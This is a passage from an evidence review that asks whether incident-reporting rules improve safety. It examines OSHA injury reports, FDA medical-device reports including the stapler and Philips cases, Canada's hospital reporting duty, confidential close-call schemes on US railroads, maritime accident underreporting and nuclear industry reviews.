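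OSHA agreed to record its decisions better and to begin the follow-up visits. But it objected that the law requires an employer only to report an injury, not to investigate it or prove the hazard has been fixed. Galassi's memo said that employers "should" send evidence, and OSHA staff told the auditors they were unsure whether they were required to obtain it. OSHA can therefore enforce the reporting requirement, but it can press employers to investigate only by threatening an inspection. The inspector general later repeated the criticism, JD Supra reported, and OSHA kept its position.

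### Did injuries fall?

Reilly and colleagues knew of no other evaluation of the duty to report hospital stays when they published their Michigan study in 2022. The study examined whether employers complied, but it also provides a rough test of whether reporting leads them to fix hazards. State inspectors visited 465 workplaces after a worker had gone to hospital, and at 246 of them (53%) the employer had still not corrected the hazard that caused the injury.

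The hazard remained at 180 of the 335 workplaces that had reported an injury (54%) and at 66 of the 130 that had not (51%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The comparison is somewhat unfair to employers who reported, because inspectors usually reached them within a month but could take up to six months to reach the others. It also leaves out employers who satisfied the state without an inspection, and they may have been the quickest to act. Even so, it does not support the idea that the duty to report by itself gets hazards fixed. After the inspections, the state made employers prove that they had corrected all 608 violations.

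There is better evidence that inspections prevent injuries. Between 2001 and 2010, OSHA gave priority for inspection to workplaces with high injury rates, and it chose some of them at random. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* uses that random choice to estimate that inspections reduced serious injuries by 9% over the following five years. Reports that lead to an inspection therefore probably prevent some injuries, although a workplace with one bad accident may differ from one with a high injury rate.

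The net gain also depends on what the inspectors would otherwise have done. Before the rule, OSHA made about 850 inspections a year in response to deaths and major accidents. JD Supra (2015) projected 3,800 to 4,800 inspections based on employers' reports in the rule's first year. Unless OSHA hired enough inspectors to cover the increase, some of these inspections replaced others. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* estimates that OSHA could prevent 66% more injuries at the same cost by better choosing which workplaces to inspect, so it matters whether reports lead inspectors to workplaces where they can prevent the most injuries.

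National injury statistics could not show whether reporting rules make workplaces safer. OSHA made about 4,500 inspections a year in response to reports, among roughly 8 million workplaces. Even if the inspected workplaces had twenty times the average number of injuries, a 9% reduction at each would lower the national total by only about 0.1%. After five years of inspections with overlapping effects, the reduction would be about 0.5%, which ordinary changes in the economy would hide.

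A staggered-adoption study is possible in principle, because states that run their own programmes brought in the rule later than OSHA. But Michigan did so in September 2015, eight months after OSHA, which leaves little time to detect a change in injuries. OSHA could learn more by choosing at random between an inspection and an employer inquiry, in cases where the director is free to choose either, and then comparing later compensation claims at the two groups of workplaces. This would show whether inquiries work as well as inspections, as OSHA assumes when it leaves most reports to employers.

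### Publicising what inspectors find

In 2009 OSHA told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to a fine above a cutoff of $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the rest. The releases went to local newspapers and trade publications. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, found that the releases led other employers to improve.

Johnson compared firms with fines just above and just below the cutoff. A firm that OSHA fined $41,000 is probably much like one it fined $39,000, but the first was more likely to appear in the newspaper. Johnson looked at other workplaces in the same industry within 5 kilometres of each firm and counted the violations that inspectors found there over the next three years. OSHA had not announced the cutoff, so firms could not try to stay just below it.

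OSHA's offices did not follow the rule strictly, and crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only about 26 percentage points. In a draft, Johnson (2017) showed how to allow for this:

*effect of a press release = difference in violations ÷ difference in the chance of a press release*

Workplaces near a firm just above the cutoff had 0.45 fewer violations per inspection than those near a firm just below it. Dividing 0.45 by 0.26 gives about 1.7 fewer violations for each press release, a 73% reduction from the average of 2.36 near firms below the cutoff.

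The result passed several checks. Johnson found no effect at false cutoffs set at other amounts, on workplaces in other industries, or before 2009 in regions that did not yet use the $40,000 cutoff. The results were similar when Johnson used only inspections that OSHA had planned in advance, which rules out the possibility that press releases merely changed which workplaces inspectors visited.

The effect weakened with distance. According to Insurance Journal's *How Shaming Works to Improve Workplace Safety* (2020), violations fell by about 36% within 10 kilometres and about 30% within 50 kilometres.

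The published paper also equates one press release with 210 inspections, a figure that depends heavily on assumptions. Johnson explained the calculation in Safety+Health's *'Regulation by Shaming'* (2020). In three years, OSHA made about 311 inspections of workplaces in the same industry within 50 kilometres of a typical press release, and these found 30% fewer violations. An earlier study had found that a single inspection reduces later violations at the same workplace by 48%. These rounded numbers give 311 × 30 ÷ 48, or about 194 inspections. The draft gave at least 40, because it counted only workplaces within 5 kilometres. Both figures count only an inspection's effect on the workplace inspected, although news of an ordinary inspection may also spread to neighbouring firms.

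The evidence on injuries is weaker. In the draft, Johnson counted inspections that followed a death or an accident that put at least three workers in hospital. Workplaces near a firm just above the cutoff had 0.13 fewer of these inspections over three years, a drop equal to 47% of the average of about 0.28. Dividing by 0.26, as before, gives 0.5 fewer accidents for each press release, which is more than the average number that occurred. The estimate is therefore probably too large by chance, and its margin of error reaches almost to zero. The published abstract also reports fewer injuries, and the fall in violations makes this plausible, but the size of the drop is uncertain.

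Firms seem to have responded because workers could use bad publicity to put pressure on them. Violations fell where unions were strong but not where they were weak, according to *Regulation by shaming* (American Economic Association, 2020). Customers can also put pressure on firms. A flavouring manufacturer lost Starbucks as a customer a week after OSHA publicised its violations, according to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy.

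Edwin Foulke, who ran OSHA before Michaels, told Safety+Health that too many things affect safety for anyone to credit a press release with a fall in injuries. Johnson's comparison around the cutoff largely answers that objection for violations, but less so for injuries. Foulke also doubted the effect would last. In Johnson's draft, it lasted for all three years of the study, but managers might pay less attention once such releases became routine. The first Trump administration ended the policy.

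### Mine-safety records in company accounts

In 2010, a disaster at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded with a law that requires mine owners registered with the SEC to list their safety citations, proposed fines and deaths in their financial reports. If inspectors find an imminent danger, the owner has to announce it within four business days. The mine-safety regulator had published all this information on its website since 2000, so the law only added another place for investors to see it.

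Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, compared mines belonging to the 151 SEC-registered owners with other mines before and after the law. Relative to the other mines, citations per hour of inspection fell by 11% and injuries by 13%, but labour productivity in coal mines also fell, at a cost of about 0.9% of revenue. The researchers published a later version in 2017 as *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*.

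The two groups of mines followed similar trends for the ten years before the law. They also responded similarly to a 2006 mine-safety law that followed earlier disasters, which makes it less likely that public anger after a disaster affected SEC-registered owners differently than other owners.

Mines report their own injuries to the regulator, so some of the 13% fall in reported injuries could reflect less honest reporting. But citations, which inspectors issue, fell by nearly as much. If inspectors had begun to downgrade violations to a kind that owners did not have to disclose, citations of that kind should have risen, but they did not. The fall in productivity also suggests that mines changed how they worked.

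Investors appear to have been part of the reason. When an owner announced an imminent danger, its share price fell by 0.41% on average, and mutual funds sold some of their shares in the company, especially funds that promise to invest responsibly. The reaction was stronger than when the same kind of danger appeared only on the regulator's website.

### Publishing what employers report about themselves

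Both studies concern publicity about violations that inspectors had found, which a firm can avoid by following the rules. When the publicity would come from a firm's own injury report, the firm can avoid it by not reporting. In the earlier example of the broken leg, an employer facing a $7,000 fine gained by reporting only if the chance of discovery was above 29%. If bad publicity from the report would cost the employer another $3,000, the chance has to be above 71%.

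OSHA now publishes much of what employers report. It releases the severe injury reports every six months, and *Severe Work-Related Injuries in the Oil and Gas Extraction Industry* uses those from 2015 to 2022 to describe which injuries occur in that industry. OSHA's *Injury Tracking Application (ITA) Data* also includes individual workplaces' yearly injury summaries from 2016 onward.

OSHA has changed its mind about publishing more detail on workplace injuries. The Department of Labor said in 2016 that open data would let employers compare their safety with that of industry leaders. Its rule that year also barred employers from policies that discourage workers from reporting injuries. OSHA's *Tracking of Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (2019) let employers send only summaries and keep the details of each case on site. OSHA's *Improve Tracking of Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (2023)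 reversed that decision for some workplaces, which have had to submit case details since 2024.

Supporters expect publishing injury data to make employers more careful. In a 2025 article, Michaels and Gregory Wagner argued that it has a "spotlight effect", encouraging employers to prevent injuries even without inspections, according to the American Public Health Association's *AJPH OSHA Workplace Injury Data Insight* (2025). They did not measure the effect, and no study published from 2024 to 2026 appears to have done so. Because the data come from employers, Michaels and Wagner also urged OSHA to fine those who underreport.

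Critics predicted the opposite, as in ISHN's *OSHA's electronic recordkeeping rule could chill injury prevention*, but that is an opinion piece. There appears to be no direct evidence that publication has made employers' records less honest, though it does give them an incentive to under-record. Suppose two factories of the same size each have 20 injuries a year, and one logs all of them while the other logs ten. The dishonest factory looks twice as safe in the public data, and a customer who compares suppliers will favour it. A factory that does not file, like many in GAO's figures, does not appear at all.

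Publication may also affect what employers write. National Law Review's *OSHA's 2024 ITA Data* (2025) advises them to document injuries accurately and to remember that OSHA uses the descriptions. Some employers may keep better records as a result, while others may describe accidents more vaguely.

Researchers could test both predictions by comparing workplaces just above the size limit for submitting case details with similar ones just below it, before and after 2024. Workers' compensation claims would provide a separate count of injuries. If claims fell more above the limit, publication probably made those workplaces safer. If logged injuries fell there but claims did not, employers were probably leaving injuries out of their logs.

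## Do reports of medical device failures lead to safer devices?

A manufacturer that fixes a faulty device can protect every patient who uses it, whereas an employer that reports an injury can usually fix only its own workplace. Device reports could therefore do more good than injury reports, if they reach someone who can warn doctors, recall the product or redesign it. Reports sometimes lead to these actions, but in two well-documented American cases this took about a decade, and no published study appears to have measured how often or how quickly reports lead to a fix.

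### The path of a report

In the United States, a report usually starts with a surgeon, nurse or patient who notices a problem. But manufacturers file more than 95% of the reports in MAUDE, the FDA's public database, according to RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals.

| Step | What should happen | How it can stall |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital or patient | Someone notices the fault and tells the manufacturer or the FDA | Nobody connects the harm with the device, or nobody reports it |
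| Manufacturer | The firm investigates and reports to the FDA, usually within 30 days | The firm decides that the complaint doesn't count, or reports it years late |
| Public database | Doctors and researchers can find the report | The reporter files a death under the wrong label, or the FDA keeps the report out of public view |
| FDA review | Staff notice a pattern | Staff have too many reports and don't know how many of the devices are in use |
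| Action | The FDA issues a warning, or the firm recalls or redesigns the device | The firm disputes the danger, and the FDA doesn't force a recall |

The FDA's review of reports is under particular strain. In 2017 the agency received several hundred thousand reports, according to its *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)*. In the period that Everhart and colleagues studied, manufacturers alone filed about 3,600 a day. In February 2025 the agency laid off about 180 people from its device centre, though it later rehired some. Everhart told AHCJ that the cuts would probably fall hardest on the monitoring of devices already on sale, because manufacturers' fees pay for the staff who review new ones.

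Reports of device failures do lead to warnings. The FDA alerts people to problems with devices on the market mainly through safety communications, and the information that prompts these most often comes from MAUDE, its database of device reports, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *About One Third of Medical Device Adverse Events Were Submitted Past Regulatory*. But this doesn't show how many dangerous patterns the FDA missed.

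### Surgical staplers

Surgeons use staplers to close tissue, which can be quicker than sewing by hand. If a stapler misfires, the patient may bleed, or the surgeon may have to switch from keyhole to open surgery.

For years the FDA let some manufacturers apply for an exemption from filing public reports on particular problems. Under this arrangement, called alternative summary reporting, they sent the information to an internal FDA database that doctors could not search. In 2019 KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices* exposed the practice. RAPS reported that it had covered about 100 devices.

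The FDA wrote to doctors about surgical staplers within days. The agency said it had received more than 41,000 individual reports on staplers and staples between January 2011 and March 2018, including 366 deaths. ECRI's *4 Ways to Prevent Harm from Surgical Staplers* adds the reports from a database hidden from the public and gives a total of 109,997 since 2011, including 412 deaths and 98,404 malfunctions. Becker's Hospital Review's *56K surgical stapler malfunctions were hidden from public* reports that more than 56,000 of the malfunctions were in the hidden database.

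A surgeon who searched MAUDE before 2019 would have found nearly nine in ten of the deaths but fewer than half of the malfunctions. The missing malfunctions mattered because a stapler that misfires without hurting anyone may injure the next patient. But the FDA had both the public and the hidden reports, so secrecy can't explain why it was slow to act. Throughout those years it kept staplers in Class I, its lowest-risk category, so manufacturers could sell a new model without submitting it for review.

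After the exposé, the FDA released 5.7 million previously hidden reports on many kinds of device in June 2019. In October 2021 it issued new guidance on staplers and moved them to a category with closer oversight. KFF Health News says the FDA began reviewing staplers soon after the story ran, but the FDA's letter describes an assessment already under way and mentions earlier warnings. The journalists probably sped up the work, but the reports had given the agency some reason to start it.

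Medical Device Network reported that a newer programme still lets manufacturers summarise malfunctions, but not deaths or serious injuries, and that the FDA publishes the summaries in MAUDE. This seems a sensible compromise, since it saves staff time without hiding the problems. However, one summary can cover many events, so counting entries will underestimate the number of malfunctions.

The stapler case shows that reports can help bring about stricter rules, but not that fewer patients were hurt afterwards. Later report counts aren't a reliable measure of injuries, because publicity probably prompted more surgeons to report.

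### Philips breathing machines

The FDA was slow to use the stapler reports it had, whereas Philips kept much of the information about its breathing machines to itself. People with sleep apnoea, who repeatedly stop breathing at night, use these machines to keep their airways open. Philips put foam inside them to reduce noise, and in 2010 users began to complain of black particles. The foam was breaking down, and users could breathe in the pieces.

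Philips withheld more than 3,700 complaints from the FDA over 11 years, according to an investigation by ProPublica and the *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette*. Fierce Biotech reported that more than 2,500 of them were over two years old when the company passed them on. Philips didn't open a formal investigation until 2019, three years after the first known tests done for the company found that foam in its devices was degrading. The recall it announced in 2021 grew to cover 5.5 million devices.

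Philips said it had decided that the complaints didn't need reporting and had later submitted them out of caution. The FDA said the company should have reported many of them. Philips had a strong financial reason to judge in its own favour. A later ProPublica article found that Philips and related companies had been late in reporting at least 60,000 complaints about their products since 2010.

It is less certain that prompt reporting would have brought an earlier recall. The withheld complaints averaged about 340 a year, while the FDA was receiving hundreds of thousands of reports annually. The agency had also left surgical staplers in the lowest-risk category despite receiving far more reports about them. But a few hundred complaints about one unusual fault might have stood out more than a large number of stapler misfires, and foreign particles in a patient's air supply are harder to blame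 on a surgeon.

How much harm the foam did is also disputed. Philips published tests suggesting that its machines were not expected to cause long-term health problems. The FDA rejected this conclusion, partly because the tests didn't account for people who had used the machines for years, according to emails obtained by ProPublica. From April 2021 until the journalists published their investigation in 2023, the FDA received 105,000 reports of problems, including 385 of deaths, MassDevice reported. The total is 28 times the number of reports Philips had withheld in 11 years. Most of the increase must reflect publicity, because users had now heard of the problem and had a reason to report it. Users can't usually know whether crumbling foam caused an illness such as cancer, so the 385 death reports don't show how many people the machines killed.

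The company later reached an agreement with the Justice Department to stop selling sleep apnoea machines in the United States and adopt new safeguards. ProPublica's *With Every Breath*, which collects the investigation's articles, also reports that a government watchdog found the FDA rarely forces manufacturers to recall dangerous devices. The agency therefore depends on manufacturers both to report problems and to agree to recalls.

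### How often does a report lead to a recall?

Recalls are fairly common. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, which covers devices that reached the US market between 2008 and 2017, estimates that within nine years manufacturers recall 12.6% of devices the FDA cleared as similar to an existing product and 32% of those that went through its strictest review. The second rate is probably higher because those devices are riskier to begin with. The study doesn't identify what prompted each recall.

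To learn whether reports give early warning of recalls, researchers would need to compare recalled devices with similar devices that were not recalled. If 90 of 100 recalled devices had earlier reports of the same fault, but so did 80 of every 100 similar devices, the reports would have given little warning. Researchers would also need the date of each event, since firms can file a large batch of old reports in the month of a recall, as happened with the glucose monitor in Everhart and colleagues' study.

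The closest evidence comes from a small study in Croatia, where health professionals have a legal duty to report device incidents but face no penalty if they don't. *Analysis of health care professionals' incident reports on medical devices in Croatia* (Šimunović, Kranjčec and colleagues, 2023) examined all 85 reports that health professionals sent to the national regulator over ten years. Only 34 described reportable events. Five of these (14.7%) led the manufacturer to take corrective action. In another 13, the manufacturer added the incident to its risk file and kept monitoring, because the number of such failures was still within the range it expected. These 18 reports are 53% of the 34, although the paper's abstract gives 68%.

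One corrective action for every seven valid reports is a high rate, but the sample is tiny, and staff probably choose the most obvious failures to report. Poor reports also stalled the process. Manufacturers often dismissed a case if they didn't know the device's batch, and fewer than half of the reports gave a batch or serial number. In most cases the reporter didn't know where the device was, so the manufacturer couldn't examine it. Almost half of the reporters had used the form for medicines, which doesn't ask where the device is.

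### Canada's duty on hospitals

Canada comes closer to a before-and-after test of a reporting duty. Manufacturers already had to report device incidents, but reporting by hospitals had been voluntary since 1965 and was rare. Parliament passed Vanessa's Law in 2014, named after Vanessa Young, a schoolgirl who died in 2000 after taking a prescription drug.

Since 16 December 2019, Canadian hospitals have had to report serious drug reactions and medical device incidents within 30 days of documenting them. Canada Gazette's *Regulations Amending the Medical Devices Regulations* (2019) defines device incidents to include failures that could cause death or serious harm if they happened again, which American hospitals don't have to report. Canada Gazette's *Regulations Amending the Food and Drug Regulations* (2019) estimated that the two requirements together would cost C$523 million over ten years,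 with hospitals paying nearly all of it, and put no dollar value on the benefits.

Canadian hospitals sent the government more device reports after reporting became mandatory. Between 2009 and 2017, a network of volunteer hospitals sent 1,476, according to Health Canada's *Annual trends for the adverse reaction case reports of health products* (2018). In the first 28 months of mandatory reporting, hospitals sent 4,408, according to Health Canada's *Mandatory Reporting by Hospitals* (2022). But almost 3,500 of these came in 2020, many of them in April and May during a surge of reports about protective equipment such as masks.

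Reporting then slowed. Health Canada's figures for later months are inconsistent, but they imply between 55 and 100 device reports a month. With about 775 hospitals required to report, the average hospital reported a device incident only once every eight to fourteen months. Hospitals seem unlikely to have so few failures to report, especially under a definition that includes near misses.

The cost estimate also suggests that the government expected more reports than hospitals filed. It averages about C$73 million a year for hospitals over ten years. They were filing about 6,500 drug and device reports a year, so each would have cost about C$11,000. Hospitals probably spent much less than forecast because they filed far fewer reports than expected.

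The rise in total device reports overstates the law's effect. Health Canada received 11,307 reports in 2017 and, according to its *Drug and medical device highlights 2020*, 39,304 in 2020. Hospitals' 3,500 reports account for only about an eighth of the increase. The rest came from other reporters, and the total had been rising since at least 2008.

Regulators also need more staff to handle more reports. Health Canada's *Joint Audit and Evaluation of the Medical Devices Program 2013-14 to 2019-20* found that staff were already late in processing and assessing incidents, and that monitoring devices on the market received only about 7% of the programme's budget. The auditors found no evidence that the delays had made devices less safe, but warned that the new reporting duty could make the delays worse. Health Canada's *Health product highlights 2021* records two regulatory actions on devices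 in 2020 and five in 2021, when the department received 39,601 reports. Many reports can concern a single device, so a low ratio of actions to reports is normal, but these figures don't show whether hospitals' reports led to any of the actions.

The reports may also not reach the people who could redesign the device, because hospitals don't have to tell the manufacturer. In April 2022 Health Canada began automatically sending manufacturers letters about hospitals' reports, but it soon paused the letters to revise them.

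The only detailed test of the law's effect on reporting concerns drugs, and its evidence is weaker than it first appears. In *Underreporting of adverse events to health authorities by healthcare professionals*, Lavallée, Corbin and colleagues (2024) reviewed the records of 500 randomly chosen patients at a heart and lung hospital in Quebec, 125 from each year from 2018 to 2021. They found 302 serious events and no sign that staff had reported any of them to Health Canada, before or after the law.

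The hospital's register, however, showed 76 reports from about 32,000 hospital stays in the first two years of the duty. If serious events were as common across all those stays as in the 2020 and 2021 samples, there would have been about 20,700, so staff reported roughly 1 in 270. At that rate, the researchers should have expected no reports among the 162 events in their samples. The study therefore shows that reporting stayed very low, but it can't show whether the law raised it from an even lower level. The researchers also counted any serious medical event in a patient taking medicine unless something ruled out the drug as the cause. Because the hospital had so many heart patients, heart disease probably caused many of these events.

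Nationally, hospitals' share of drug reaction reports rose from 1.3% to 9%, according to a Health Canada evaluation quoted by Western Standard, a Canadian news outlet. The legal duty to report seems to have made hospitals report more than they did voluntarily, but still far less than the law requires. In British Columbia, developers tried to make reporting easier by building drug reports into the software that clinicians already use. Earlier work had suggested that legal duties and training would have limited success, according to *Developing and implementing a new health information technology innovation*.

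### Searching health records for harm

If doctors and manufacturers report so few failures, regulators could look for the harm themselves. In active surveillance, researchers search the records of everyone treated with a device and compare their outcomes with those of similar patients treated with another device. According to BMJ Group, an editorial published with Everhart and colleagues' study argued that this approach is essential to making devices safer and that MAUDE can only supplement it.

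Suppose 1% of patients bleed badly after an operation with most surgical staplers, but 2% do with a faulty model. If surgeons use each kind on 5,000 patients, the records should show about 50 cases with the other staplers and 100 with the faulty model. If staff report only 5% of cases, the FDA would receive two or three reports about the other staplers and five about the faulty model, and it wouldn't know how many operations were done with either.

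Resnic and Majithia (2017) made a similar case, adding that there was little evidence that the expensive follow-up studies the FDA orders from manufacturers work. They proposed spending the money instead on national device registries and continuous checks of their data. The FDA has been developing a national system for this kind of data since 2012, but it was still only planning to add active surveillance when it replaced summary reporting.

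Health Canada counters that reports help it to detect new, rare or serious problems and are often the first sign of a new one. In 2013 a Canadian health professional reported that a patient taking the dementia drug donepezil had suffered severe muscle breakdown, a risk the drug's Canadian label didn't mention. Health Canada looked for similar cases in Canada and abroad, concluded that the drug could cause the condition, warned the public and had the label changed. If a failure affects one patient in 100,000, there is about a 90% chance that the records of 10,000 patients would contain no cases.

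Searching records also works only if researchers know what to look for. Hospital files clearly record bleeding during surgery, so active surveillance would probably have worked well for staplers. They don't record black dust in a breathing mask at home, and the illnesses that users feared are common enough that a modest increase would be hard to spot. The users' complaints described the fault itself, years before anyone could have measured an effect on their health.

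Since June 2025 Britain has required manufacturers to actively track the safety of their devices once patients are using them, according to the MHRA's *First major overhaul of medical device regulation comes into force* (2025). Firms must now look for problems instead of waiting for complaints, but they also have the most to lose from finding one. A regulator with access to health records can check for itself, using reports to decide where to look. If the FDA had received the first foam complaints in 2010, it could have begun comparing the health of Philips users with that of people using rival machines years before the recall, provided that the records showed which machine each patient had.

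## Do confidential reports work better than compulsory ones in rail, shipping and nuclear power?

People who see a dangerous fault often keep quiet because a report could get them or their employer into trouble. American aviation deals with this by running a confidential reporting scheme alongside a compulsory one. Airlines must report accidents and certain serious incidents to federal investigators, while pilots, air traffic controllers and others can report close calls and smaller mistakes confidentially. The confidential scheme is run by the space agency NASA, which cannot punish anyone and removes names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator waives the penalty for an unintentional breach if the person reports it to the scheme within ten days and it involved no accident or crime.

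The confidential system dates from the mid-1970s and had received more than 1.1 million reports by 2013, but the number of reports does not show that it prevents accidents. Toffel and Short (2007), in *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up*, note that almost thirty years after it began, GAO found no formal national programme for measuring its effectiveness. Railways offer better evidence because they copied the model closely and tested it.

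### Close calls on American railroads

US railroads must report to the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) any accident that causes injuries or enough damage. In 2002 FRA researchers noticed that accidents caused by human error had barely fallen in a decade. The accident database recorded what had happened but not why, and workers had reasons not to explain. Under a 1908 law, injured railroad workers receive compensation only if they prove that the company was negligent, and the amount depends on how much each side was to blame.

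The FRA therefore began piloting its Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) in 2007. A worker sends a report to an outside body such as NASA, which removes identifying details and passes it to a team of managers, union representatives and FRA inspectors. The team looks for causes and recommends fixes to senior managers. Workers can also escape discipline for some mistakes that managers already know about, such as damaging a misaligned switch by driving a train through it. The FRA does not sanction the railroad for events its staff report.

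*Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation* (Ranney, Davey and colleagues, 2019) followed four sites for five years each. The FRA paid for the evaluation.

| Site | Outcome | Change at the site | Change in a comparison area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freight A | Human-error derailments per 100,000 cars moved | 4.85 to 2.87 (−41%) | 2.15 to 2.35 (+9%, could be chance) |
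| Passenger A | Derailments a month caused by damaged switches | 0.80 to 0.56 (−30%), in months of high use only | None |
| Passenger B | Yard derailments a month | 3.2 to 2.6 (−20%, could be chance) | None |
| Freight B | Human-error derailments a year | 3.8 to 2.2 (−41%, could be chance) | 103 to 62 (−39%) |

Freight A provides the best evidence that the programme works. Reports there led to specific fixes, including a camera in the yard and reflective markers that made it easier to see which way a switch was set. But the site's derailment rate began at more than twice the comparison area's, so it had more room to improve, and it was still higher afterwards. Managers also gave the evaluators no figures on derailments with other causes. If those had fallen just as fast, something other than the reports probably caused the drop.

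Derailments at Freight B fell by the same percentage, but they fell almost as much in the parts of the railroad without the programme. Without that comparison, Freight B would have looked as successful as Freight A. The two passenger sites had no comparison area, so an industry-wide improvement could explain their results too.

The result for Passenger A needs even more caution. The evaluators compared "high use" months, in which workers had reported at least one damaged switch, with all the others, including almost four years before the programme. This made sense because crews used to try to mend damaged switches themselves to avoid punishment, and when they did it badly the next train would derail. Once workers could tell a manager safely, the manager had the switch repaired at once. But the evaluators found a significant effect only when they divided the months this way, and they used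 a different division for injuries, which were 18% lower in the more active period. Having more ways to divide the data makes it easier to find an effect by chance.

Some of the other gains partly result from the programme's design. Disciplinary hearings at Passenger B fell by 39%, saving an estimated $890,000, but the programme protects workers from discipline, so hearings would have fallen even if staff broke just as many rules. Ranney and colleagues rejected suspensions of drivers' licences as a measure of speeding for the same reason. They found no other reliable measure, so they could not tell whether the programme reduced speeding, the kind of close call workers reported most often.

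It is hard to tell whether the sites that volunteered were already improving. The statistical tests compare average rates before and after, so a decline that was already under way would look like an effect. The comparison area makes this explanation less likely at Freight A, but not at the passenger sites. The three sites with apparent gains also had a committed senior manager and union members who helped make the fixes. They might have reduced derailments without a confidential scheme.

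The number of reports was a poor measure of success. Freight B's workers filed more than three times as many reports per person as workers at any other site, but many seemed to want protection from discipline and gave few details. Management had meanwhile introduced a harsher disciplinary system, and one man lost six months' work over an offense related to his own report. The share of staff willing to report there fell from 82% to 62%, while at Freight A and Passenger A it rose from half to 83%.

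### Why the big freight railroads stayed out

Both freight sites eventually left the programme. Freight A did not trust NASA and the planned national database to keep its identity secret. Freight B wanted to protect workers only if every member of the crew reported, which the national unions would not support. By August 2022, only 23 of the nearly 800 US railroads had joined, according to GAO figures published by HSToday.

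In February 2023 a freight train carrying hazardous chemicals derailed at East Palestine, Ohio. The next month, all the largest freight railroads promised to join the Federal Railroad Administration's (FRA) confidential reporting programme. The engineers' union, BLET, says that they did not keep that promise, except for a pilot at Norfolk Southern, and that they want to keep the power to discipline workers. The union has a stake in the dispute, but the FRA's own evaluators had already found the programme far less popular with freight railroads than with passenger ones.

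The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) describes a confidential reporting pilot at three terminals of one large freight railroad. Workers doubted that the company would keep its promises on confidentiality and discipline. The pilot was due to last only a year, like earlier safety initiatives that the railroad had dropped. Many reports lacked the detail needed to find causes. One terminal's team replaced outdated terminology that was causing a safety problem. The team agreed that other terminals probably had the same problem but did not recommend the change to them.

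### How many shipping accidents go unreported?

There is good evidence on how often compulsory reporting fails in shipping, but almost none on confidential reporting. Serious accidents should be reported to the flag state, the country where the ship is registered. Hassel (2010), in *Underreporting of maritime accidents to vessel accident databases*, compared the 2005–2009 records of eight flag states with a commercial database, IHS Fairplay. He matched the accidents by hand, used capture-recapture to estimate how many were missing from both lists, and concluded that about half of all accidents went unreported.

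Canada's authority had recorded at most 74% of the estimated accidents to its ships, and Fairplay at most 62%. If the two lists are independent, the share missing from both is

*(1 − 0.74) × (1 − 0.62) = 0.26 × 0.38 ≈ 10%*

This is the thesis's estimate of the share of Canadian accidents that nobody reported. The equivalent figures are 41% for Norway and 56% for Britain. The authorities in those two countries had each recorded only a little over a third of accidents. These coverage estimates are upper limits, since serious accidents are likely to be on both lists.

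The average of one half is less certain than the Canadian example suggests. The share of accidents that the authorities recorded was estimated at 74% in Canada but only 7% in Greece, and Hassel gave the most weight to Norway, Britain and Canada because their data were better. Fairplay held only 4% of the estimated American accidents, probably because the US Coast Guard also records many small accidents that a commercial database leaves out. This mismatch makes the estimated total too high.

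According to Hassel, some accidents go unreported because crews and owners do not know the local reporting procedure, or because companies fear delays or damage to their reputation. These missing accidents can distort safety rules, because the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, uses accident statistics to decide which risks need regulation. Dugan and Utne (2023), in *Evaluating Differences between Maritime Accident Databases*, therefore examined whether some types of accident go unreported more than others. If owners report collisions more reliably than engine-room fires, regulators will worry too much about collisions and too little about fires.

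Seafarers can also report close calls confidentially, for example to the British charity CHIRP. No published study appears to have tested whether such reports reduce accidents at sea. The figures therefore show that a legal duty leaves large gaps in reporting, but not that a confidential scheme would fill them.

### Public reports and private reviews in nuclear power

Operators of American nuclear plants must telephone the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) within one, four or eight hours of certain events, depending on their urgency. For many events they must also send a written report within 60 days, explaining the causes and the planned corrections. The NRC publishes these reports.

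In nuclear power, the industry runs the confidential channel. Electricity companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. Its inspection teams, which include staff from other plants, visit each plant about every two years, and INPO circulates lessons from events across the industry. The public does not see its plant reviews, but company heads learn how their plants compare, and a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance premium. INPO holds operators to account in private, whereas NASA's aviation system keeps reporters anonymous and does not judge anyone.

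Reactors had far fewer unplanned shutdowns in the decades that followed, but it is impossible to say how much of the improvement came from reporting. Around the same time, the NRC stationed permanent inspectors at the plants and tightened the rules on training and emergency planning. Later, competition in electricity markets gave owners another reason to avoid shutdowns. Every operating company had to report to the NRC and belonged to INPO, so there are no American plants outside these schemes to use for comparison.

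Researchers can attribute a specific fix to reporting when one plant reported a fault and others then checked for it. They could test the effect of reporting more widely by comparing faults that prompted an industry alert with similar faults that did not. If only the first group became rarer after the alerts, the shared reports probably caused the decline, because peer pressure and stricter inspection should affect both groups.

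Neither confidential nor compulsory reporting helps if nobody recognises the danger. Staff at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had seen acid deposits on the reactor's lid for years. In 2002 workers discovered that leaking acid had eaten a deep hole in the lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure.

### Does leniency bring honesty or shelter negligence?

Penalties give people a reason to hide mistakes, but immunity can let a careless firm escape the consequences. In a paper on incident reporting by AI developers, Wei and Heim suggest that a regulator that wants both learning and accountability may need a separate system for each. They cite an estimate that American aviation's reporting systems, which are largely voluntary for wildlife strikes, capture 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. By contrast, Reilly and colleagues found that employers in Michigan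 reported only about 44% of known cases in which workers were hospitalised, although the law required them to report these. Nobody is punished for a bird strike, so the comparison suggests that blame can matter more than legal compulsion, though bird strikes are also harder to overlook than many workplace injuries.

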